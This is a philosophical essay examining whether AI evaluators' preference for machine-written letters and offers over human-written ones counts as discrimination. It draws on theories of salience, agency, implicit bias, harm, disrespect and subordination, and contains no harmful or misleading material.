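Lippert-Rasmussen lists three features that make people readier to see unequal treatment as discrimination: the line between the groups is sharp, each person belongs to only one group, and it is easy to tell which. The line between humans and AI agents is fairly sharp, though it may be hard to tell them apart in writing.

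Unassisted people have none of these features. Help from a model ranges from one corrected sentence to a whole letter. The bookkeeper may write one application alone and the next with a model, and the employer often cannot tell which is which. "Unassisted" describes how someone wrote a particular text, and it describes a person only if she regularly writes that way.

The bookkeeper could still have a complaint even though she could use a model herself. Similarly, an employer who dismisses a convert for her faith discriminates, even though she chose that faith and could leave it. Thomsen quotes the legal philosopher Tom Campbell's point that what matters is "the propriety of the requirement", not simply whether someone can meet it. The bookkeeper's employer therefore needs a reason for preferring letters that a model wrote.

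Whether unassisted people could become a salient group is easier to judge by comparison with other traits.

Left-handed people cannot easily switch hands, but in most countries their handedness now makes little difference to how others treat them. Their main difficulty is with scissors and desks designed for right-handed people. Evaluators may disadvantage people who write without AI in the same impersonal way. Unlike most left-handed people, many of these writers could switch without much trouble.

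Illiteracy is far more salient. It affects work, shopping and dealings with officials, and many people hide it. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that people unqualified for virtually any job might become a salient group if others could easily recognise them. But employers often have a good reason to require reading, whereas the unassisted bookkeeper, who wrote her own letter, may have every skill the job needs.

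Lacking a car is the closest comparison. Some people can't afford one, some can't drive, and some would rather cycle. It hardly matters in a city with good trains, but in a suburb without buses it can determine where people work and shop and whom they visit. An office there that hired only car owners for jobs that involved no driving would impose a pointless expense, much like the gate tax. Even so, people without cars seldom see themselves as a group, and someone too poor to buy a car has a stronger complaint than someone who prefers a bicycle.

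Similarly, some people write without AI out of habit, others by choice, and the rest because they lack the money or skill to use it. A few may refuse to use models on principle and come to see this as part of who they are, but that would not be enough to make them a salient group on Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination. He discusses early Indonesian nationalists, for whom being Indonesian was crucial when few other Indonesians thought it important. On his definition, colonial rulers who singled them out for being Indonesian were not discriminating, because the group was not yet salient.

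By his standard, unassisted people are not a salient group today. They could come closer to being one if using a model became as necessary as owning a car is in that suburb, and if others began to draw conclusions about the character or competence of people who did not use one. Eidelson and Thomsen do not require a salient group, so the question does not arise for them.

### Humans as such, or some humans?

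The bookkeeper's letter may lose because it shows signs of her class, race or nationality. Laurito and colleagues could not distinguish this from a response to human prose in general.

Models can respond to such marks. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), which Laurito and colleagues cite, compared how models judged speakers of African American English and of standard American English. The texts did not mention race, but the models matched the speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Although the models tested are now old, the study shows that a model can penalise a group based on its language alone, without any name or label.

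The existing data on machine prose are only suggestive. The AI–AI bias was much larger for product descriptions than for paper abstracts. Scientific abstracts follow strict conventions and probably show less of the writer's background, so the difference could arise because evaluators penalise signs of that background. A simpler explanation is that the human judges disliked GPT-4's advertising copy. In the résumé experiment, most of the bias remained after Xu and colleagues controlled for grammar, so mistakes alone are unlikely to explain it, but grammatical sentences can still show where their writer grew up.

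Laurito and colleagues suggest measuring the stylistic differences between their human and machine texts, then looking inside the models for the concepts that drive the choice. A more direct test would vary authorship and social marks separately. Researchers could recruit writers with different dialects, schooling and first languages, and give them and a model the same facts about a product. Copy editors would then remove the social marks from some of the human texts, and speakers of each dialect would add them to some of the machine texts. Evaluators would score all four kinds. The results might look like this, with invented scores out of ten:

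| | With social marks | Without social marks |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrote it | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Model wrote it | 5.2 | 6.0 |

In this example, social marks cost a text 0.8 points whoever wrote it, and machine style adds 0.2. Suppose that half of ordinary human texts carry such marks and machine texts carry none. The average human text then scores 5.4 and the average machine text 6.0. The gap between them has two parts:

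gap = s + m × k = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

Here s is the advantage of machine style, m is the share of human texts with social marks, and k is the penalty for those marks. Two-thirds of the apparent bias against humans would be a penalty on some people's backgrounds. If the marks made no difference and machine texts scored 0.6 points higher in both columns, the bias would be against human prose in general.

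Unlike the original experiment, this one could not use human judges as its standard, because people may share the prejudice against a dialect. A seller's dialect is no evidence of a towel's quality, so penalising it is a bias even if every human shopper would do the same.

A harder problem is that all prose carries signs of social background. Standard written English is the style of people with a certain schooling, so the copy editors would be replacing one set of signs with another. Machine prose may have an advantage partly because it sounds like people with that schooling.

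If social marks explained most of the bias, it would hardly matter whether humans are a salient group, because the people who lost out would belong to groups that Lippert-Rasmussen's definition already covers. A well-schooled trader who wrote his own offers would have little to fear. But an applicant with a stigmatised dialect would have a strong reason to pay the gate tax and have a model rewrite her letter, because that would hide where she came from. Ali Hassan would similarly have got more interviews by applying as Erik Karlsson.

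## Whether a machine can discriminate

On most definitions, discrimination needs someone to do the discriminating as well as someone to suffer it. A simple argument says that a model cannot be the one who does it:

1. To discriminate is to treat someone worse for a reason, namely that they have or lack some trait.
2. Only something with attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, can act for a reason.
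3. A model has no attitudes.
4. So a model cannot discriminate.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But it would also apply to a model that rejected every applicant named Ali Hassan, so anyone sure that such a model discriminates has to reject a premise.

### Acting for a reason

The first premise is close to Gardner's definition. Causal definitions do not require a reason, but without some limit they cover too much. A narrow doorway keeps out wheelchair users because they use wheelchairs, but nobody thinks the doorway discriminates, though its builders may have. "Treatment" seems to require something that acts, which would exclude the doorway.

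In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma states the usual view that agents are intentional beings that perform acts. People and dogs are agents, but trees are not, because growing leaves is not an act. Himma adds that only people can deliberate on reasons. A dog that was once beaten by a man might growl at every man it meets. It would be treating men worse because they are men, without having weighed any reasons, and few people would blame it. An agent can therefore treat others worse because of a trait without being to blame.

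*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) does not require an agent to have a mind. It defines an agent as a system that responds to stimuli, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it changes state. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on which of its features an observer chooses to describe. An evaluator that receives two letters and returns a choice meets only the first. A purchasing agent that checks the stock every morning and keeps notes on late deliveries plausibly meets all three, if the observer counts the notes as part of the system.

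Floridi and Sanders also define good and evil without reference to minds. An agent is good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If an auditor required evaluators to choose machine-written product descriptions at most ten percentage points more often than people do, all five evaluators in the product experiment would fail, whatever went on inside them.

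This is a useful way to set standards for software, but it doesn't refute the second premise. A threshold on results cannot distinguish the call-centre manager who dislikes Nigerians from the one who rejects anyone customers could not understand. Floridi and Sanders show how a mindless system could do something bad, which they explicitly separate from being responsible for it. Whether the bad thing is discrimination depends on why the system did it.

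### Whether models have attitudes

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that some AI systems are intentional agents. He defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. If the best explanation of a system's behaviour refers to states like these, he takes that as evidence that the system really has them. The fact that the system runs on simple arithmetic is no objection, because people are made of cells that have no beliefs.

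List excludes systems that can be explained equally well without goals, such as a thermostat or a simple chess program. Saying that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees is only a figure of speech.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) similarly concludes that "language agents", whose internal representations are in ordinary language, can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. It allows that theorists who define mental states by the roles that scientific psychology discovers in humans may deny that a system built so differently could have such states.

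Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, takes the opposite view. He distinguishes thoughts that mean something to the thinker from signs that mean something only to an observer. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there is none, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty, since the reading meant nothing to the thermometer. Keshet puts language models in the same category as the thermometer. They calculate a probability for each possible next word, and a procedure then picks one, often partly at random. He argues that this randomness is not choice, and that a model never takes its outputs as its own commitments. It may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding.

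The two disagree about whether explaining a system's behaviour well is enough to show that it has beliefs. Keshet replies that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps to predict it but does not show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. List's version of the argument partly anticipates this, since he treats explanatory success as evidence of beliefs rather than as what it is to have them. Keshet's reply to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causal roles, is weaker. He says that matching a person's inputs and outputs is not enough, but functionalists also care about the causal steps between them. His account of training covers only the prediction of existing text and omits the later stage, in which developers reward models for their own outputs.

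Keshet concludes only that models cannot be morally responsible. Even if he is right, that is not enough to establish the third premise. A dog can act, though it presumably makes no commitments in Keshet's sense. List agrees that intentional agency is not enough for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought.

List's test may have different results for different systems. Pagan and colleagues were able to explain the differences between the writing models' scores by textual properties, such as closeness to the job advertisement. If an evaluator's choices can be predicted from such properties, there is little need to credit it with goals, and it resembles the chess program. A purchasing agent that compares suppliers, revises its plans and negotiates over several weeks is much harder to explain without goals. The third premise is therefore more plausible in the applicant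 case than in the supplier case.

Having attitudes would not be enough to make the purchasing agent a discriminator, however. It might want good towels at a low price and have no view about humans. The experiments with labels and groups suggest that models do not usually treat people worse for being human. If the agent still discriminates against human traders, it must do so without a hostile belief or desire, as some people seem to do.

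### Implicit bias in people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) explains how people can act on prejudices and stereotypes without intending to. In its example, Frank believes that women and men are equally suited to careers, but he distrusts feedback from female colleagues and hires men over equally qualified women. If Frank discriminates, then someone can discriminate without being conscious of the reason.

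In the Implicit Association Test, the best-known measure of implicit bias, participants sort words into categories as fast as they can, using two keys, instead of giving their opinions. In one round, women's names share a key with words about family, and men's names share the other with words about careers. In another round, the names swap keys. Most people are slower and make more mistakes when women's names share a key with career words, and the score reflects the difference. In a review of more than 700,000 people who took a version about race, over 70% of white participants more easily paired white faces with positive words and black faces with negative ones.

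The scores correlate only weakly with what people say about themselves, at about 0.2 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An individual's score also varies considerably over weeks, although country averages are stable.

Researchers disagree about what the test measures. On one view, Frank has two attitudes towards women, one that he reports and one that he does not. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls the second kind an "alief", a habitual combination of perception, feeling and impulse. On a rival view, an attitude is a disposition. For Eric Schwitzgebel, to believe that women are men's equals is to be disposed to speak, judge, feel and act accordingly. Frank does only some of this, so in Schwitzgebel's view he is somewhere between believing and not believing it. Edouard Machery also treats attitudes as dispositions, and thinks the test measures only one of their components. Critics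 reply that calling a bias a disposition may only redescribe the behaviour that the bias is meant to explain.

If a model has no feelings, it is a poor candidate for having an alief. It could still have at least part of a disposition, because it reliably makes certain choices.

In *Implicit Bias is Behavior*, the psychologist Jan De Houwer defines implicit bias without requiring an inner state. He defines it as behaviour that is automatically influenced by cues to someone's social group, where "automatically" can mean quickly, unintentionally, unconsciously or in a way that is hard to control. The definition doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is wrong or anyone is to blame for it. *The “Implicit Bias” Wording Is a Relic* (Corneille and Béna, 2022) discusses a stricter definition by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, who count only unconscious effects of such cues. That definition is hard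 to apply to machines, since calling an influence unconscious suggests that the system is conscious of something else.

### Johnson's argument

In *Algorithmic Bias* (2021), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that a program can have the same kind of bias as a person without representing any stereotype. She imagines three people who each try to help an elderly colleague, Jan, join a video call. The first believes that old people are bad with computers, and says so. The second sincerely denies this, but still goes straight from thinking that Jan is elderly to thinking that she needs help. The third does not consider her age. He knows that she trusts Fox News, an American television channel with a mostly older audience, and concludes that she must be bad with computers.

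The second colleague might have an unconscious belief about old people, but Johnson shows that a simple program can take the same step without one. The program stores the ages of some people and whether each is good with computers. It classifies a newcomer by a majority vote of the five people nearest in age. Suppose the newcomer is 68, and the nearest five are 64, 66, 70, 71 and 73. If four of them are bad with computers, the program classifies the newcomer as bad with computers too.

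The code contains no rule that old people are bad with computers. The pattern comes from the examples, but the program behaves as though someone had written such a rule. Johnson calls this a "truly implicit" bias and thinks some human biases may work the same way. If the programmer replaces age with trust in Fox News, the program will still tend to mark down older people, even though it has no information about age.

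This is a strong argument against requiring a belief *about the group*. If the second colleague discriminates, and her thinking works like the program, then discrimination doesn't require such a belief. But she still has other beliefs and wants to help Jan, so the bias belongs to an agent. The program may have no attitudes at all. Johnson leaves open whether theories of meaning, emotion or moral responsibility will distinguish human bias from machine bias.

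### Does the preference for machine prose fit?

An evaluator looks a little like Frank, since it shows no bias against texts labelled as human but still tends to choose machine prose. The preference is also hard to control, which is one of De Houwer's conditions for being automatic. When Xu and colleagues told three models to ignore the source of a text, most of the preference remained in two of them.

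The comparison fails in two ways. First, Frank reacts to signs that someone is a woman, and an obvious one such as her name is enough, but the word "human" has no comparable effect on most models. They are more like the third colleague, who reacts to something that happens to go with age.

De Houwer points out that experimenters must show that people are responding to skin colour, for example, and not to how familiar a face looks. Experimenters testing evaluators would likewise have to separate the signs of human authorship from everything else that differs between the texts, such as relevance to the advertisement. The product and résumé experiments did not fully do this. Until someone does, it is safer to say that evaluators have a bias about prose that disadvantages unassisted people than that they have an implicit bias against those people.

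Second, Frank hires in a way that violates his own principle, and he might be ashamed to learn this. If Keshet is right, a model's statements about fairness express no conviction, so those statements and its biased choices are just two kinds of output. On List's view, a sophisticated agent might really have the goal of treating traders fairly, and its preference for machine-written prose could then frustrate that goal.

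Johnson also warns that removing a proxy can make decisions less accurate. In the data she cites, women wrote roughly 14% to 16% of published philosophy papers but made up about a quarter of philosophy faculty. Counting publications when hiring therefore disadvantages women, but a committee that ignores publications loses information it usually considers important. An employer who told an evaluator to ignore how closely a letter matches the advertisement would face the same trade-off.

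### The model, the deployer or the developer

In *Discrimination Revised*, the legal scholar Costanza Nardocci (2026) rejects the common view that discrimination by an AI system is really human discrimination because there is always a human behind the system. She argues that people choose the data and the categories, but the more a system learns for itself, the less its programmers control the outcome. She concludes that AI has agency and that the discriminatory conduct is partly human and partly automatic. The lack of control is real, but it does not establish agency, because an avalanche is also outside anyone's control and has no agency.

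The deployer is usually a company, which is itself an unusual kind of agent. List thinks that a well-organised company can have goals and make choices in its own right, much as an AI system can. People readily say that a bank discriminates, although it has no feelings, so they cannot dismiss the idea of a discriminating AI agent just because it has no feelings. They could still object that the bank's decisions depend on people who have feelings.

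Developers sometimes build other people's prejudices into a system. Johnson describes a program that St George's Hospital Medical School used to screen applicants. The program's author copied the pattern of the staff's own choices, following a careful analysis of how they made them. In 1988 an inquiry found that the program unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names.

Language models learn from far more text, and their developers probably never intended a preference for machine prose. But developers can influence what models learn. Hu and colleagues found similar levels of favouritism towards "we" over "they" in ordinary web text and in many models, which suggests that the models learned it from such text. Filtering the training data limited this favouritism in their small model, but no one has shown that filtering would remove AI–AI bias.

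Responsibility also depends on what people knew. Suppose a small accountancy firm that has never heard of AI–AI bias buys a screening tool, and the tool rejects the unassisted bookkeeper. If a prejudiced recruiter had rejected her instead, he would have discriminated, and so would the firm through him. If the firm hadn't known about his prejudice, it would be less to blame, but he would still have treated her the same way. When a model rejects her, there may be no one who discriminated on the firm's behalf, and whether the firm's procedure itself discriminates depends on the definition of discrimination. Any fault lies in not checking the tool for bias. The developer has less excuse than the firm because it sells the tool to thousands of firms and can test it before release.

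Now suppose the firm runs twenty old letters and their AI-polished versions through the tool. The tool picks the polished version sixteen times, and the firm keeps using it because changing suppliers would be a nuisance. Like the restaurant owner with racist customers, the firm still has no wish to disadvantage the people who lose out. But the owner deliberately selects by race, whereas the firm tolerates a tool that favours a style. That difference may matter to whether the firm discriminates, but it does little to excuse the firm, which knows about the problem and could reduce it, for instance with a panel vote like the one Xu and colleagues tried. If the bookkeeper has been wronged, the firm is now clearly among those who wronged her.

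The hardest case is a hotel chain whose AI purchasing agent trades for a year without anyone reviewing its orders. List quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks AI systems do not act independently but in collaboration with the humans who "initiate, supervise, and manage" them. In the hotel case, people only started the process. List replies that a system can make its own choices over long periods, such as a military drone that watches a coastline and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. The hotel case is therefore the best one for saying that the model itself discriminates.

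It does not excuse the hotel chain. An owner who lets a purchasing manager order freely has still chosen not to check the orders. Keshet holds that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions, though this leaves them to argue over how much each one bears.

Those shares become harder to settle if the agent learns. It might record that offers in a certain style led to prompt deliveries, and stop reading offers in any other style. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a system that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Here the developer did not write the rule, and the chain has never seen it. The developer could be negligent for selling an agent that can adopt such rules unnoticed, and the chain for not monitoring it. But negligence is a different accusation from discrimination,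 and neither the developer nor the chain rejected the textile firm for being run by a human.

### Injustice without a discriminator

The outcome could also be unjust even if nobody discriminates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences. Thousands of employers using the same few models do not fit that description. Each employer might have taken reasonable care, and unassisted applicants might still be rejected almost everywhere.

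Some psychologists already explain human bias this way. Keith Payne and colleagues compare implicit bias to the wave that spectators make in a stadium. Where someone is sitting is a better predictor of when they will stand up than how they feel about the wave. On this view, bias belongs mainly to situations, which would explain why average scores for large groups are stable while individuals' scores fluctuate.

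Floridi and Sanders, in *Artificial Evil*, similarly describe harms from autonomous software that fit neither of the traditional categories of moral evil, such as torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes. An earthquake is a misfortune, but harm from a hiring system can be an injustice because people set up the system and can change it. If a town knows that its river regularly floods one poor district and could easily build a wall, the residents have a complaint about the next flood even though nobody caused the rain.

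On this view, the duty to correct a biased evaluator falls on whoever can do so most easily, whether or not they are to blame. That will often be the developer, since one change to a model affects every employer who uses it. Calling the result an injustice but not discrimination also addresses Eidelson's worry about using the word too broadly. The drawback for the bookkeeper is that she can ask for a better system but cannot accuse anyone of discriminating against her, and legal remedies that depend on finding a discriminator may be unavailable to her.

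## What makes discrimination wrong, and whether it applies here

An evaluator might give higher marks to letters in Garamond than to identical letters in Arial. If the unassisted bookkeeper used Arial and lost the job to an equally qualified man who used Garamond, she could fairly complain that a typeface has nothing to do with keeping accounts. Yet few people would think rejecting her over a typeface was as bad as rejecting her because she is a woman. Whether a preference for machine prose is more like a preference for a typeface or more like sexism depends on what makes discrimination wrong, and philosophers have proposed several explanations.

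### Merit

One explanation of why discrimination is wrong is that people should get jobs based on their ability to do them. Sophia Moreau's *Faces of Inequality* describes a related view, which some scholars find in American constitutional law, that it is wrong to classify people by irrelevant traits. On this view, a university that turns away a black student because of his race wrongs him, since race is irrelevant to admission. Turning away a white student because of his race would wrong him in the same way, even if his social status did not suffer.

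On this view, the bookkeeper has a complaint if the style of her letter is no guide to her bookkeeping, as does the textile trader if the style of his offer is no guide to his towels. The bookkeeper's rival is equally qualified, so she did not deserve the job more than he did. She can object only to a rule that would have rejected her even if she had been slightly better. If machine prose adds half a point to a score out of ten, an applicant who merits 7.4 loses to one who merits 7.0 and has a machine-written letter.

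A half-point bonus for Garamond would have the same effect as one for machine prose, so the merit view gives no reason to think a preference for machine prose is worse than a preference for a typeface. The view also implies that a racist employer does nothing worse than an employer who favours a typeface and misjudges ability by just as much, which suggests that it misses what is wrong with racism.

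Ignoring merit is not always discrimination either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who hires by tossing a coin, which is irrational but does not discriminate against anyone. But the restaurant owner with racist customers has a sound business reason for his hiring policy and still discriminates. Limiting the merit view to traits that people cannot change would not fix it, because that would exclude religion along with typeface and unaided writing.

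A similar view holds that discrimination is wrong because it keeps people from getting what they deserve. Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Is discrimination wrong because it is undeserved?*, replies that wrongful discrimination sometimes brings people closer to getting what they deserve. Suppose a sexist employer rejects a woman who, unknown to him, forged her references. She did not deserve the job, but he still discriminated against her.

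### Harm

The typeface may seem trivial simply because it does so little harm. In his 2006 article, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because it harms people, and that the harm matters more when it falls on those who are badly off or who deserve better. This would explain why mistreating a poor and despised minority seems worse than mistreating a privileged group, and why favouring disadvantaged applicants may be acceptable.

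One of two applicants for a job has to lose, so the weighting makes a large difference. Suppose the job would add 10 units of well-being to either bookkeeper's life and both are equally deserving, but the unassisted one is poorer, so that each unit counts 1.5 times as much for her. (These figures are invented, and Lippert-Rasmussen does not specify the weights.)

Unassisted applicant gets the job: 10 × 1.5 = 15

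Assisted applicant gets the job: 10 × 1 = 10

Average for an impartial evaluator: (15 + 10) ÷ 2 = 12.5

Compared with an impartial evaluator, one that always chooses machine prose loses 2.5 units per hire, while one that always chooses Garamond loses nothing on average, provided that poorer applicants use Garamond as often as richer ones. If unassisted applicants were mostly richer, favouring machine prose would do some good on this calculation. But the calculation leaves out the gate tax, the price applicants pay for AI assistance, which has no equivalent for Garamond because changing a typeface is free.

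Lippert-Rasmussen gives two reasons why discrimination against salient groups usually does more harm than an employer's whim. Stigma spreads, because treating one black person as inferior leads others to see black people in general that way. Rejections also accumulate, and the harm to a person probably rises steeply after a certain number. Unassisted applicants attract little stigma as long as nobody knows why evaluators reject them. Their rejections could still accumulate, but so could those of applicants who use Arial, who are not a salient group, if evaluators shared a preference for Garamond.

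On the harm account, whether the supplier case is wrong depends on who gains and who loses. If a rich company's agent wins orders that would have gone to a struggling family firm, the gain goes to people who need it less. If a workers' cooperative uses the agent and the human trader is a millionaire, the account gives little reason to object. Lippert-Rasmussen also thinks it makes no difference in itself whether harm falls on the person discriminated against or on a bystander, so a weaver's lost wages may count for more than the lost profit of the man who wrote the offer.

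Critics object that a single employer contributes almost nothing to such harm. Arneson's *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?* (2006) describes people whose mild racial preferences about their neighbours together cause great social harm, though on some moral theories none of them acts wrongly. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that we should judge whole sets of acts as well as single ones. That reply is easier to apply to AI than to neighbours, because one developer may supply the evaluator that thousands of employers use.

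A deeper objection, from Slavny and Parr's *Harmless Discrimination* (2015), is that discrimination can be wrong without harming anyone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an employer fires a woman because he dislikes women, but persuades everyone that her work was poor. She finds a better-paid job, nobody learns his motive, and women as a group are no worse off. He still seems to have wronged her. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that the employer's character is bad here, not his act. Another reply, which the encyclopedia draws from Arneson, is that people should follow a rule against discrimination even in harmless cases, because they would do more harm by judging case by case.

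If we make the same changes to the bookkeeper's story, so that she finds a better job the next week, never hears about the evaluator's preference, and other unassisted applicants lose nothing, hardly any complaint remains. The fired woman's employer still showed contempt for her even when the harm is removed, whereas the evaluator may have had no attitude towards the bookkeeper at all. This suggests that harm matters more to the case against machine preferences than to the case against sexism.

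### Disrespect

If the harmless firing is still wrong because it shows contempt, disrespect may be what makes discrimination wrong. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander originally argued that the disrespect lies in a false belief that the victim has lower moral worth. Lippert-Rasmussen tests this idea with two scientists who perform painful experiments on animals. One believes that animals have lower moral status than humans, while the other believes they are our equals and experiments on them anyway. If animals really are our equals, only the first scientist holds a false belief, but that scientist does not seem the more disrespectful of the two.

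Eidelson avoids this problem by looking at how people reach their decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks respecting someone as an equal means trying to find out their interests and giving those interests the same weight as anyone else's. Both scientists fail to do this, and so does the employer who fires the woman.

If a model has no regard for anyone, it cannot show disrespect in this sense, but whoever deploys it can. Suppose a landlord knows that his letting agent turns away black tenants, and keeps the agent because the rent arrives on time. He may have nothing against black people, but he treats their interest in finding a home as less important than his convenience. He would be just as disrespectful if the agent were a computer program.

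The accountancy firm that knowingly keeps its biased tool is in a similar position. One way to tell whether the firm discounts unassisted applicants' interests is to ask what it would have done if the tool had marked down graduates of the partners' own university. If the partners would have replaced the tool within a week, they care less about unassisted applicants than about people like themselves. If they would have put up with that fault too, they are careless towards all applicants, which is a different wrong.

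A firm that never tested the tool has a better excuse, but not a complete one. According to the encyclopedia, Moreau argues that people who unintentionally cause unjustified disadvantages can be negligent, because they did not give equal weight to the interests of those affected when deciding. A firm's degree of fault would then depend partly on how easily it could have discovered the preference.

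A firm could show the same disregard for applicants who use Arial. But an applicant who would have to buy help or stop doing her own writing has more at stake than one who only has to change a font. It is also easier to imagine a firm thinking that people without AI skills don't matter than thinking so of Arial users.

In the supplier case, a hotel chain need not care about a trader's profits as much as its own, but it must not favour one trader's interests over another's without justification. Faster answers seem a good enough justification for choosing AI agents. The chain would be more open to criticism if it knew its purchasing agent's preference served no purpose but kept it because the losers were only small traders.

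Disrespect can also mean failing to treat someone as an individual. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Eidelson argues that treating people this way requires a kind of respect that he explains in terms of autonomy. It does not forbid generalisations, which everyone has to use. The bookkeeper might say that her letter was her one chance to present herself in her own words, and that the evaluator marked her down for taking it. But an employer who reads no cover letters gives nobody that chance, which hardly seems disrespectful. Her complaint is therefore stronger if the employer asked for a personal letter and then used an evaluator that favours impersonal ones.

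The main objection to such accounts is that an act can be permissible even when someone does it for a bad reason. A man who saves a drowning child only for the reward still acts permissibly. By this reasoning, a deployer's indifference is a fault in the deployer and does not make the rejection wrong. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who defends the general principle, makes an exception for discrimination. An employer may dismiss staff for many reasons, but not because they are women. It is less clear that the exception covers indifference to people who write their own letters.

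### Demeaning messages

A law that sends black passengers to the back of the bus would be wrong even if the seats there were just as comfortable. Hellman (2008), in *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, argues that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans them. Whether it does depends on what the act expresses, given a society's conventions and history, and not on what the discriminator intends or how the victim feels. Moreau explains that, for Hellman, demeaning someone also requires the power to put them down. An employee who spits at her boss insults him, but normally cannot lower his status.

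On this account, preferring one typeface to another is not wrongful discrimination. A Times Higher Education review of Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* describes an admissions officer who rejects applicants whose names do not begin with "A". In Hellman's view, this does not demean them, because the practice is too isolated to have any social "traction". A hidden preference for machine prose resembles the officer's rule, because writing one's own letters has never been a mark of inferiority and a rejected applicant receives the same polite email as everyone else.

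An openly stated preference could be different, depending largely on the wording. "We give extra marks for letters written with AI" might be taken as a clumsy request for software skills. "We do not read what people write for themselves" is closer to an insult, while "Applications in Garamond only" just sounds fussy. In the supplier case, a large hotel chain might announce that it no longer deals with humans. The chain would have power over small traders, and its announcement could suggest that people are unfit to do business. But most people would probably take it as a statement about cost or speed, because everyone would know that people own the hotels. The announcement would be more demeaning in a society that already regarded human work as second-rate.

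The reviewer objects that people easily invent new distinctions, which can soon become cruel, especially when resources are scarce. Hellman's account seems to offer no protection until a distinction has acquired a demeaning meaning, and by then the damage may be done. Another problem is that an employer can avoid sending a demeaning message by keeping its preference secret, even though secrecy makes it harder for applicants to adapt. Hellman can reply that secrecy may be wrong for some other reason, since her account need not explain every wrong an employer can commit.

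Another objection is that meaning may not matter in its own right. A tourist who innocently repeats a foreign slur says something demeaning, but if nobody suffers and he is not at fault, it is hard to see what he did wrong. An evaluator that produced a demeaning message without understanding it would resemble the tourist. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni answers that some messages do a special kind of harm by denying people recognition of an identity they value. A woman fired for her sex may suffer this harm, but the bookkeeper would suffer it only if she saw writing for herself as part of her identity.

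### Subordination

Moreau agrees that discrimination often lowers people's status, but denies that it does so only by sending messages. A restaurant that requires waitresses to wear tight clothes and heels may send a message about women. The outfit also makes it harder for the waitresses to move than for their male colleagues, whatever anyone thinks it means. Moreau's own theory is that discrimination is wrong when it fails to treat people as equals, which it can do in several ways.

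One way discrimination can wrong people is by keeping their social group subordinate. Members of such a group have less power than others and are less likely to be believed. Others hold them in contempt for the trait they share, and stereotypes make this treatment seem natural. Everyday arrangements can add to the problem. For example, a step at a shop door suits people who walk and makes someone in a wheelchair appear to need special treatment. Moreau calls such arrangements "structural accommodations".

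An evaluator that favours machine prose works somewhat like the step, because it suits applicants who use models and makes other applicants look like exceptions. But Moreau does not think every such arrangement is unjust. Shops that close at night inconvenience people who work night shifts. If those people were all doctors and judges, the closures would not lower their standing. The closures are more troubling where night workers are mostly cleaners and guards from immigrant groups that others already mistrust.

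Unassisted applicants could be in either position, because the evidence on machine prose does not yet show who they are. If most were senior accountants with excellent reputations, losing marks for style would not make them anyone's inferiors, but it would worsen an existing disadvantage if most were older migrants whom employers already considered backward.

The typeface fails this test because users of Arial, like people with bushy eyebrows in Moreau's example, are not a group that others look down on. This could change if a typeface came to mark social class. In Tudor England, the law reserved certain colours of velvet for high-ranking noblemen, so preferring those colours would have meant preferring a class of people. If only graduates of expensive schools used Garamond, and everyone knew it, preferring Garamond would be objectionable too.

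In the supplier case, human traders would be subordinated only if they had a lower standing than some other group across much of social life. AI agents do not have that higher standing today. The closed business networks that Laurito and colleagues imagine could eventually give the agents' owners such a standing, and human traders would then be subordinate to other people.

Critics can ask whether subordination is bad only because of the harm it does or the disrespect it shows. If so, it adds no new reason to object to the evaluator. It would still explain why the same rejection is worse for the migrant than for the senior accountant, since the rejection adds to disadvantages she already faces.

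### Freedom and access

Some complaints of discrimination have little to do with social rank. In Colorado, a baker refused on religious grounds to make a wedding cake for two men. Another bakery then gave them one for free, but this did not settle their complaint. Moreau thinks they had lost "deliberative freedom", the freedom to make decisions without having to treat a trait, or other people's assumptions about it, as a drawback. They should have been able to plan their wedding without worrying about what bakers thought of gay people.

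Nobody has a right to complete deliberative freedom. A believer whose religion requires a pilgrimage to a remote shrine, for example, cannot demand that others pay for the journey. Moreau holds that people have a right to a particular deliberative freedom when denying it fails to respect them as capable of running their own lives. It matters whether the burden reflects their own choices or other people's assumptions about them, how much of their lives it affects, and whether most people face it too.

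With every application, the bookkeeper has to consider whether writing it herself will count against her. She may be in the pilgrim's position if she is only adapting to what other people want, as everyone has to. But if human readers do not share the evaluator's preference, she is bearing the burden of a fault in the software, and respect for other people's choices does not justify that.

But the evaluator probably makes no assumption about what sort of person she is or what work suits her. This weakens her claim, because Moreau treats such assumptions as especially important. Someone who refuses to use AI for religious reasons has a stronger claim, more like that of Moreau's Muslim employee, whose employer makes her choose between her job and her prayers. A trader who had to hide that he was human in every negotiation would also have a serious complaint. By contrast, an applicant who learns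 about the typeface can quickly change it and never think about it again.

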